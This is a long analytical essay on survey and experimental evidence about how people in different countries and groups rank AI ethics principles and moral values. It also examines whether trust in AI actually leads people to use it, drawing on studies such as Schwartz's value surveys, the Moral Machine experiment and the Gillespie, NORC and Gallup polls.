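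Results also depend on the options researchers offer. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports a Singaporean experiment with 596 people, in which responsibility accounted for 31.5 per cent of the total importance of the six features, explainability 27.7 per cent and discrimination 15.9 per cent. Researchers usually calculate such shares from the gap between the best and worst version of each feature. Accuracy will therefore look unimportant if all the programs on offer are between 90 and 92 per cent accurate, but it may outweigh everything else if they range from 60 to 95 per cent. Privacy was not among the six features, so the experiment cannot show whether Singaporeans rank it as the Chinese or the Australians do.

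In *Designing Artificial Intelligence-Powered Health Care Assistants to Reach Vulnerable Populations*, South African university students valued privacy and being able to use the assistant in a language that suited them. Language is rarely listed as a principle in its own right, so an experiment that started from the standard list would have missed it. The students also wanted personal health advice and information about nearby clinics, which would require them to share data. In *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology*, Wein (2026) argues that researchers could find out how Kenyans and others weigh such values against each other, but that nobody has yet demanded and funded the work.

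### The public and the people who build AI

People in one country can disagree about the principles as much as people in different countries. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) compared 516 members of the American public with 140 people who work on AI in the United States. Each person picked the five most important of twelve values. Among the public, 76 per cent picked safety, and more than 60 per cent picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

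When two values conflicted, both groups put privacy before performance and fairness, and safety before transparency and autonomy. They agreed less on whether developers should put fairness or performance first, and the public split almost evenly. The setting affected this choice more than any personal characteristic did. People favoured performance for medical programs and film recommendations, and fairness for banking and advertising. In a separate study, Carroll and colleagues also found that fairness matters most for loans.

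Liberals were more likely than conservatives to put fairness before performance. People who reported experiencing discrimination were no more likely to do so than those who didn't. About half of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with a quarter of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27 per cent of the gap between the two groups' views of fairness. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of the industry.

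The wording of a principle may also affect how people rank it. Safety came first among the American public in Jakesch and colleagues' study, but Americans in Carroll and colleagues' experiment gave six other principles more weight than non-maleficence. Jakesch and colleagues had also planned to use "non-maleficence", but replaced it with "safety" after people in trial surveys did not understand it well. The two studies used different methods and lists of principles, so the wording may not explain the whole contrast. It also cannot explain why Australians, who read the same English text as the Americans, gave non-maleficence nearly four times as much weight as the Americans did.

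Practitioners' priorities may differ by region, but the evidence is very thin. In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of whom had helped to develop AI. Those with development experience said they considered privacy more than any other principle in their work, then transparency, and democracy and the rule of law least. The researchers also asked requirements analysts, who decide what a system has to do, which principles they prioritise. Privacy was the most common choice in Europe (89 per cent) and North America (67 per cent). Elsewhere it came third, behind democracy and the rule of law (62.5 per cent) and the prevention of harm (50 per cent).

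Baldwin and colleagues suggest that Europeans and North Americans emphasise what their laws already require, such as data protection. That is plausible, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only about nine Europeans, fifteen North Americans and eight people from the rest of the world. If so, "62.5 per cent" is five of those eight people, and the order would have changed if two answers had been different.

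Other research on practitioners cannot fill the gap. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. About 80 per cent of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Researchers know very little about which principles engineers in Shenzhen and Bangalore put first, though those engineers build systems that hundreds of millions of people use.

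## How far moral values differ between and within countries

Chinese respondents gave privacy less weight than Germans did, but the experiments could not show whether this reflected a deeper moral difference or something else, such as hopes for economic growth. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied moral values for much longer, and in many more societies, than anyone has studied AI principles. If basic values clashed around the world, people might still agree on principles such as fairness for different reasons, but that agreement would be less stable.

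### Ten values in 63 countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people in many situations, and sorts them into ten types. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compares how people in 63 countries rate these types. Respondents rated 56 or 57 specific values, such as equality and wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), and the researchers averaged the ratings for each type. The three sets of samples covered adults of many kinds in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students in 54 nations.

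| Type of value | What it covers | Rank among adults | Rank among teachers | Rank among students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Helping and being honest with people close to you | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for yourself | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Equality, social justice, care for all people and nature | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
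| Conformity | Obedience and self-restraint | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for customs and religion | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Status, wealth and control over others | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Most nations came close to this average order. In the 13 adult samples, a nation's ratings typically correlated at 0.92 with the average of the other nations, where 1 is a perfect match. The lowest correlation was 0.80, for Chile.

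Groups can rank values in a similar order and still rate them differently. The average ratings of teachers and students correlate at 0.93, but the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten value types. For instance, teachers care more about tradition and security, and students more about pleasure.

The main exception was black Africa, where teachers and students put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. African students' ratings correlated at only 0.73 with the worldwide average but at 0.94 with those of students in other African countries, so they seem to share a different ranking of values. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first. Answers from some of these samples were unreliable, which may exaggerate the contrast. But the study may also understate it, because the only African sample among the 13 adult samples was made up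 of employed white South Africans.

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the usual order is so common because all societies face similar problems. Families and other close groups fall apart without mutual help, so parents teach benevolence early and often. Fairness to outsiders matters more once people meet strangers at school and at work. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as tentative, and the ratings do not test it.

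Universalism and self-direction, the values most closely related to fairness and autonomy, therefore rank high in most of the world. But people who share a value may apply it differently. Earlier research cited in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) found that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less strongly. In Turkey, people who rated equality higher were slightly less likely to support gender equality.

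Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values matter. The three groups often described different behaviour. In a second study, however, participants could usually tell which value a behaviour expressed, even when only people from another country had mentioned it. An engineer who asks local users for examples of unfairness may get a different list in each country, even if everyone would recognise all the examples as unfair.

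### Dividing the variation

Researchers estimate how much people disagree about values between and within countries by comparing the distance between national averages with the spread of opinion around each average. For example, if four people in each of two countries rated the importance of obedience from 0 to 10, researchers would compare the gap between the two countries' average ratings with the variation among the four ratings in each country.

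| | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Country B | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 |

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The mean of all eight ratings is 6. Each country's average is 1 away from it, so the variance between countries is 1² = 1. Within each country, the ratings are 3, 1, 1 and 3 away from the national average, so the variance within countries is

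(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5.

The total variance is 1 + 5 = 6, and differences between the countries account for one-sixth of it, or about 17 per cent. If you paired each person from B with each person from the other country, the person from B would give the higher rating in only 10 of the 16 pairs.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared differences in values between and within countries, using three datasets covering about 169,000 people. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity seemed to be a value shared within cultures but not between them.

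Later estimates vary. Hanel and colleagues report that country explains on average 2 to 12 per cent of the variation between individuals. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, give a range of 6 to 26 per cent for individual types of value. By either account, roughly three-quarters or more of the variation lies within countries. Falk (2016) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that altruism, trust and willingness to return favours differed substantially between countries, but even more within them.

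These shares overstate how much values vary within countries, because the variation measured includes careless answers and passing moods as well as real disagreement. The split may also change over time. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield (2013) thinks Fischer and Schwartz would have got a different result some decades earlier, because people in isolated, rural communities had more uniform values than people in modern cities do.

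A small share can also have large effects. In the example, half of the people in B rate obedience at 8 or higher, compared with a quarter in A. If only those people campaigned for strict schools, B would have twice as many campaigners. Smith and Bond point out that national averages predict other facts about countries, but not how an individual will behave. They suggest treating the averages as signs of institutions, such as schools, laws and family structures, which can differ between countries even when the people in each country disagree among themselves.

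### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Questionnaires mostly reach people who can read and are used to numerical scales, but anthropologists' descriptions of small societies also cover people who aren't. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used such descriptions to test a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour.

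The researchers searched a large archive of ethnographies for passages about morality in 60 societies, which earlier scholars had chosen to represent all regions of the world. They found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two researchers read every paragraph and judged whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the prediction, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had considered relevant. The last column shows how well the two sets of judgements agreed before the coders discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

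| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that people approve (of 60) | Initial agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 | 0.75 |
| Helping family | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 0.47 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 0.56 |
| Being brave | 32 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 | 0.14 |

Of 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. However, seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed approval of respect for property. The researchers found no significant difference between regions in how often the seven behaviours appeared.

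The result is strong evidence against the claim that any moral rule is as likely as its opposite. It is weaker evidence about each behaviour separately, particularly fairness, the one closest to the principles of trustworthy AI. Suppose that 28 per cent of all societies disapproved of dividing disputed resources fairly. A random sample of nine would still miss all of them about one time in twenty, because

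0.72<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.05.

For property, with evidence from 54 societies, the corresponding figure is only about 5 per cent of societies.

The coding also made positive judgements easy to reach. Any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, although the phrase may have been the anthropologist's own. The third coder could not find counterexamples in the paragraphs that the first two had set aside. The coders disagreed on fairness mainly because the third counted all sharing, while the other two counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. Praise for sharing was common in the ethnographies, so fairness in a broader sense may be much more widespread than the figure of nine societies suggests.

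The journal published other scholars' comments alongside the article. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued that morality covers more than cooperation, since people everywhere also have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban objected that people tend to favour whichever version of a norm benefits them. In an experiment they cite, one player did three times as much work as another for a joint reward. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the reward in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split fairer. Both valued fairness, but they disagreed about its meaning because of their positions in the game, without any difference of culture.

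In their reply, Curry and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain all of morality and that they could not measure how strongly societies hold each value or which takes priority when values conflict. Their impression was that societies rank the values differently, with some putting family before the wider group and others the reverse. The study therefore supports the claim that societies agree on what counts in favour of an action, but it offers little evidence about how they rank these values.

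Privacy is the closest of the other AI principles to one of the seven behaviours, because the researchers counted respect for people's homes and personal space under property. Transparency has no counterpart among them.

### Where regions have grown apart

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981, and its results show lasting differences between regions. The best-known summary is a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. *Cultural values and digital gap* explains that the map places countries on two dimensions. The first runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular ones, and the second from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. The 2023 version sorts countries into eight groups, including one called African-Islamic.

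Countries' average answers moved apart on 27 of 40 survey questions between 1981 and 2022, according to Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), which analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They moved apart most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and on whether children should learn obedience. On homosexuality, the spread of national averages more than doubled.

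The share of people who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 per cent in the first Australian survey to 18 per cent in the latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. More often, only one group of countries changed much. Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more tolerant, while average views in Asia and Africa changed little. The gaps widened mostly in the earlier rounds of the survey and then levelled off. An eighth round, scheduled for 2024 to 2026, should show whether they have stayed level.

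Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries' values have become more alike. Countries with similar incomes have held similar values throughout the period. Regional cultures could explain these patterns, but so could other things that neighbours share, such as trade, religion and television.

The consensus that Fischer and Schwartz found in data that included the World Values Survey is compatible with the growing disagreement that Jackson and Medvedev found. Fischer and Schwartz asked how much of the variation between individuals lies between countries, while Jackson and Medvedev asked whether national averages are moving apart. Averages can move apart while the differences between them still account for a minority of the variation. The survey questions also differed. Schwartz's types are abstract goals, such as caring for others, while the questions with the widest gaps concern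 particular acts, such as divorce.

Another comparison suggests that people can have similar concerns but disagree about what is acceptable. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a 2025 study, people in many societies considered 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. They could object that a behaviour was inconsiderate, vulgar or senseless. When the researchers split the societies into a more individualistic half and a less individualistic half, people in both halves raised each objection to much the same behaviours.

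The usual AI principles don't mention divorce or euthanasia, and they have little to do with most of the questions on which countries differ most. But those questions affect AI systems that talk to people. If a gay teenager asks a chatbot for advice, it has to say something, and an answer that most Swedes would consider respectful may offend most people in Pakistan.

### Dilemmas about cars and trolleys

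Dilemmas show what people give up when they cannot have everything they value. Edmond Awad and colleagues built a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill (*The Moral Machine Experiment*, 2018). It collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The possible victims differed in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing the road legally.

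The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's, which means that visitors choosing between young and old saved the young about three times in four.

The researchers used a computer to group 130 countries by their preferences and found three clusters. The Western one included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one included Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, so it does not match any one religion or philosophy. The Southern one consisted largely of Latin American countries and countries with French influence. The clusters differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also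 had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

These visitors chose to take part, and most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Such people may have more in common across countries than older generations do. But if the website attracted students in one country and a wider public in another, some of the differences between countries may reflect differences in who visited.

The design also affected the answers, because visitors had to choose one group or the other. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to treat both groups equally in 2020, most did so for characteristics such as age and sex. This matters because the preferences that Awad and colleagues found conflict with a principle of trustworthy AI. A car that saved the young over the old would discriminate by age, and a German government commission had ruled out such distinctions in 2017. People in many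 countries can therefore share a moral preference that conflicts with the principles.

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, Awad and colleagues (2020) used the same website to present three older problems. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. In the first, you can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the second, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one. In the third, you have to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

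Of all participants, 81 per cent approved of the sacrifice in the first case, 72 per cent in the second and 51 per cent in the third. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the level of approval varied considerably. People were less likely to approve in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones, including several in East Asia. The researchers suggest that someone who refuses to sacrifice a person looks like a safer friend, which matters more to people who cannot easily find other friends. If that is right, social conditions explain part of what could look like a difference in basic values.

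A separate team led by Bence Bago and Balazs Aczel (2022) ran trolley experiments in 45 countries. People in all three Moral Machine country clusters objected more to sacrificing someone when it required physical force. The team found no strong link between people's judgements and how individualistic or collectivist they were.

### What people want from chatbots

To learn how people around the world want chatbots to behave, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for the PRISM dataset. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many of them on controversial subjects, and rated the models' answers. The topics they chose depended partly on country and age. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in almost every other region, younger people were more likely to discuss relationships and job hunting, and older people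 were more likely to discuss elections. The models' ranking also depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. But only the British and American samples were representative of their countries, and the conversations were almost all in English, so PRISM is better evidence that people differ than of how much countries differ.

OpenAI ran a smaller exercise in August 2025 to get public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible answers to contentious questions, and the company compared their rankings with those that followed from the document. The rankings mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and kept others. For instance, participants favoured letting its models produce political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined to allow this. A thousand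 people are too few to compare many countries, and they judged answers only to selected questions, so their agreement with the document doesn't show that people worldwide accept it.

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 15,000 people, representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. This can make studies overstate agreement, because when every answer on offer expresses similar values, people with different values have to choose on other grounds, such as clarity.

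Country matters more when people judge what is offensive. In *D3CODE* (2024), Aida Davani and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English-language comments were. Ratings differed substantially between regions, but individuals' moral concerns also shaped them. A company could therefore set a separate standard for each region and still offend many people in every region. Letting users adjust a chatbot's tone and its approach to controversial subjects would accommodate more of the disagreement, but the company would still have to decide which answers to refuse to give anyone.

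### What the findings imply for pluralism

Schwartz's respondents seem to care about several things, but that does not prove the pluralist view that no single value underlies them. His questionnaire lists values separately, so it would have produced separate ratings in any case. Someone who thinks only well-being ultimately matters can still rate freedom, loyalty and safety highly, because each makes lives go better.

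The ethnographies also fit either view. Curry and colleagues count seven moral values but trace them all to cooperation. A pluralist can accept this as an account of how people came to admire bravery and fairness, and still deny that cooperation is the only thing that makes them good. The American philosopher David Wong (not Pak-Hang Wong, who writes on Confucian ethics) drew a pluralist conclusion in his comment on the article. He doubts that any theory can justify a uniquely correct answer to every serious conflict of values. His example is a son whose father has stolen a sheep. Confucius thought that the son should not report him, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Counting the societies that side with each would not settle who was right.

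Complete agreement would not refute pluralism either. If everyone ranked benevolence first and power last, the ranking would still contain ten types of value. A shared ranking shows which value people prefer when two conflict, but not whether both are forms of some deeper value.

Surveys can, however, test factual claims that philosophers use in their arguments. The philosopher Jesse Prinz wrote in 2007 that examples of moral universals are hard to find, and the ethnographies of 60 societies count against that. The trolley experiments bear on the argument over whether only the number of lives matters. Anyone who thinks so has to judge all three cases alike, because one person dies and five live in each. A pluralist can say that another value is at stake, such as not using a person as a mere tool. Since people in all 42 countries were more reluctant to push the man than to divert the trolley,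 the reaction is hard to dismiss as a Western habit. It could still be a mistake that people everywhere make, perhaps because humans evolved a horror of violence at close quarters.

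## Whether people who trust AI use it more

People who disagree about why the principles are right may still agree that following them has practical benefits. Companies and governments often argue that people come to trust trustworthy systems and adopt the systems they trust. Gillespie and colleagues call trust in AI and in its responsible use "central to sustained acceptance and adoption". If that is correct, a bank that makes its loan-scoring program fair will gain customers wherever people care about fairness.

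The argument has four steps:

1. When developers make a system more trustworthy, people come to believe that it is.
2. People who believe that AI is trustworthy are more willing to trust it.
3. People who trust AI are more likely to accept it, meaning that they approve of its use.
4. People who accept AI use it more.

Opinion surveys cannot test the first step, because they record what people think of AI systems, not how good the systems are. Testing it requires experiments in which researchers change a system or what people know about it. Surveys do provide evidence about the other three steps.

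### What predicts trust and acceptance

Gillespie and colleagues used the answers to their 47-country survey to build a statistical model of four possible drivers of trust in AI. The last column of the table multiplies each driver's coefficient by 0.43, which measures how strongly trust predicts acceptance.

| Driver | What it covers | Coefficient for trust | Contribution to acceptance through trust |
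|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional safeguards and confidence | Believing that current laws and safeguards are adequate, and that companies and public bodies use AI in the public interest | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Expected benefits | Believing that AI brings benefits | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| AI literacy | Training, self-rated knowledge and feeling able to use AI | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Perceived risk | Concern about the harm AI may do | −0.08 | −0.03 |

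The coefficients are standardised, so they can be compared with each other. If two people are alike on three of the drivers, but one's confidence in institutions is one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), the model predicts that this person's trust will be 0.62 standard deviations higher.

Confidence in institutions also predicts acceptance directly, even among people who trust AI equally, with a coefficient of 0.17. Its total effect in the model is therefore

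0.62 × 0.43 + 0.17 ≈ 0.44.

The total effect of expected benefits is about 0.32, of which only 0.10 comes through trust. For example, a patient who expects a quicker diagnosis may approve of her hospital's AI program whether or not she trusts it. By contrast, most of the effect of confidence in institutions comes through trust.

These figures fit the second and third steps of the argument, but the largest one is hard to interpret. The model measures whether people *think* the safeguards are adequate. In the same survey, 43 per cent thought so, although most people did not know of any law or policy in their country that applied to AI. Many of them must have been giving a general impression. The driver also overlaps with the trust it is supposed to predict. Someone who thinks technology companies will use AI in the public interest has come close to saying they trust AI, so part of the 0.62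 may come from measuring one attitude twice.

### Why a single survey cannot show cause

Each person took the survey once. The researchers chose the direction of the arrows in the model, from confidence to trust and from trust to acceptance, but the same answers could fit a model with some arrows reversed. For example, an accountant whose firm makes her use AI may come to approve of it before she trusts it.

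Something else may also cause both trust and use. Suppose half of a country's workers have desk jobs, and 80 per cent of these trust AI and 80 per cent use it. Among the other half, who do manual work, both figures are 20 per cent. Suppose too that within each group, people who trust AI are no more likely to use it than people who don't. In the whole workforce, the share of trusting people who use AI is

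(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.68, or 68 per cent,

and the share of the others who use it is

(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.32, or 32 per cent.

A researcher who had not asked about jobs might conclude that trust more than doubles use, when it has no effect at all.

Education may play this part in the United States. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Among graduates, 61 per cent had at least some trust in information from AI and 78 per cent used AI in their personal lives. Among people with no more than a high-school education, the figures were 41 and 50 per cent.

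NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible, but its figures cannot confirm it. Gallup found a similar link in a 37-country survey published in September 2026, and it also does not know whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, quotes Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell as saying that "the biggest unanswered question is causality." Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly to see whether trust rises before or after use.

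Gillespie and colleagues describe the four drivers as pathways to the adoption of AI, but the outcome in their model is acceptance, which is an attitude rather than a behavior. A retired man may approve of programs that read X-rays and never use AI himself. A copywriter may think that chatbots are ruining her profession and still use one all day to keep up with her colleagues.

In the survey, employees' trust in AI for work correlates at 0.46 with how often they use it at work. Squaring this gives 0.21, so differences in trust can account for about a fifth of the variation in frequency of use. That is a substantial link by the standards of survey research, but many people could still use AI without trusting it.

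### Use without trust

Sixty-six per cent of the people in the 47 countries said they used AI regularly, and 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 per cent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Ipsos also reported in 2026 that people use AI tools they do not always trust.

The gap between trust and regular use depends on what counts as regular. Gillespie and colleagues counted employees as regular users if they used AI at work at least every few months. By that standard, 58 per cent were regular users, slightly more than the 53 per cent who trusted AI for work. But only 31 per cent used it every week, so by a weekly standard, regular use would be less common than trust.

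NORC avoids this problem by reporting trust separately by how often people use AI. People who used AI more often trusted it more. Eighty per cent of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 73 per cent of weekly users, 56 per cent of occasional users and 20 per cent of people who never used it. Still, weighted by the size of each group, these figures imply that about three in ten users had little or no trust in AI's information. Only 5 per cent of all respondents had "a lot" of trust.

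The link is weaker when one compares age groups.

| Age | Trust AI's information | Use AI in personal life |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 73% |
| 30–44 | 42% | 65% |
| 45–59 | 55% | 66% |
| 60 and over | 50% | 50% |

Americans aged 30 to 44 trusted AI the least, but they used it about as much as people aged 45 to 59 and much more than people over 60. Each group had so few respondents that a difference of a few points means little, but the gap in use between 30-to-44-year-olds and the oldest group was 15 points.

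One reason people use a tool they do not trust is that they can often check the result. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the landlord risks very little, because they can read the draft before sending it. But 42 per cent of the employees who used AI told Gillespie and colleagues that they sometimes or often relied on its output without evaluating it, and another 24 per cent said they did so rarely.

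People also use AI because they feel pressure to. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI at work, and 43 per cent sometimes or often felt unable to finish their work without it. As in O'Neill's point about tap water, the behaviour of people who cannot easily opt out is a poor guide to their trust. Some people use AI without knowing it. Ninety per cent of respondents used platforms such as social media, but half did not realise that these rely on AI.

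People may also trust AI in one respect but not another. In all 47 countries, people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effect on society. A student may use a chatbot because she trusts it to explain photosynthesis, even if she does not trust it to keep her messages private.

The trust that goes with using AI may have little to do with most of the principles, which matters for the claim that trustworthiness brings adoption. NORC asked only about trust in the information AI provides, and Gallup only about whether it is accurate. Diego-Rosell acknowledges that trust can also concern safety, fairness, transparency and privacy. Surveys like these could show a strong link between trust and use even if nobody chose an AI system for its fairness.

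### When use rises and trust falls

Comparing the same countries at two dates is a harder test of whether trust and use go together than a single survey. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, while trust in AI at work declined meaningfully in ten of the countries. Trust fell from 77 to 56 per cent in Brazil and from 43 to 27 per cent in Japan.

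The results show that use can grow quickly without any growth in trust, but trust may still affect use. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 per cent. Better tools and keen employers could have raised use by more than the loss of trust reduced it.

Gillespie and colleagues think some of the decline happened because people who used AI more saw more of its errors. NORC suggests nearly the opposite, that familiarity builds confidence. Both could be right, since experience may raise confidence among people who expected little of AI and lower it among those who expected it to be always right.

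Use and unease have also risen together in the United States. According to NORC, the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent in November. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found in June 2026 that concern was still growing. According to the figures in TechSpot (2026), 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and the share who were more excited had halved from 18 to 9 per cent. Concern is not the same as distrust, since a person can fear losing her job to AI because she trusts its answers.

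### Why some people do not use AI

If distrust were the main obstacle to adoption, people who avoid AI should say so. Of the employees who never use AI at work, 58 per cent told Gillespie and colleagues that it was not useful or needed for their job, and only 12 per cent cited distrust. About 27 per cent of all employees never use it, so those who cite distrust make up

0.27 × 0.12 ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent, of employees.

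Winning over every one of them would raise the share who ever use AI from 73 to about 76 per cent.

However, people don't always know or state their real reasons. A nurse who suspects that a chatbot invents drug doses may tick "not useful" because a tool she has to check every time saves her no time. Distrust may also lead people to use AI less without giving it up, which we can't learn by asking people who never use it. Work is also only one setting, and distrust may keep more people away from medical AI, because a patient deciding whether to let a program diagnose her has more at stake than an office worker tidying up an email.

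### Richer and poorer countries

Gillespie and colleagues also found both trust and use to be higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, as classified by the International Monetary Fund. Microsoft, however, estimates that use is higher in developed countries. According to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), 27.5 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used a generative AI tool in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 per cent in developing ones. The gap had widened by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025.

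| | Emerging or developing | Advanced or developed |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI (Gillespie and colleagues) | 57% | 39% |
| Accept its use (Gillespie and colleagues) | 84% | 65% |
| Say they use it regularly (Gillespie and colleagues) | 80% | 58% |
| Used a generative AI tool in early 2026 (Microsoft) | 15.4% | 27.5% |

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people online, and their respondents in poorer countries were unusually well educated. Microsoft tries to cover everyone of working age, including people with no internet connection. Both findings could therefore be right, since connected, educated people may use AI more in Nigeria than in Finland even if the population as a whole uses it less. The two also define use differently. According to Our World in Data, Microsoft's figures cover 19 AI tools, leave out people with less than 90 minutes of observed computer activity a month,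 and use regional averages for some countries.

The Star reports that Microsoft attributes the divide to unequal access to the internet, digital skills and electricity. Where people lack these, trust cannot raise use much. A farmer who would trust an AI program to identify a crop disease still needs a charged phone and a signal to use it.

Egypt shows the risk of relying on one survey. Gillespie and colleagues list it among six emerging economies with consistently high trust, acceptance and use. But when Gallup asked Egyptians how they felt about AI, negative feelings outweighed positive ones. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings led in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, and Gault names the exceptions as Egypt, Palestine and the United States. The two surveys of Egypt took place more than a year apart and asked different questions,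 but Gillespie and colleagues' online sample may also have missed Egyptians who were more worried about AI.

### Why attitudes differ between countries

Worry about AI is common in rich countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in the West, and Diego-Rosell told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top. Some of these countries also use AI heavily: Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts use at about 42 per cent in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, both in the top ten.

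Gallup calls this a paradox, because frequent users tend to trust AI more and worry about it less. Both patterns can be true at the same time.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who use AI | 60% | 20% |
| Share of users who worry | 50% | 20% |
| Share of non-users who worry | 70% | 40% |
| Share of all people who worry | 58% | 36% |

In each country, people who use AI worry about it less than people who don't. But country X has both more users and more worry than country Y, because something other than use makes everyone in X more worried.

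Income is an obvious candidate for that other cause. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), a chapter of Pew Research Center's September 2026 report on a 37-country survey, describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in those countries are also more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs. But income cannot be the whole explanation. *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew's report on a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that about half of Brazilians and about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 per cent of people in wealthy South Korea.

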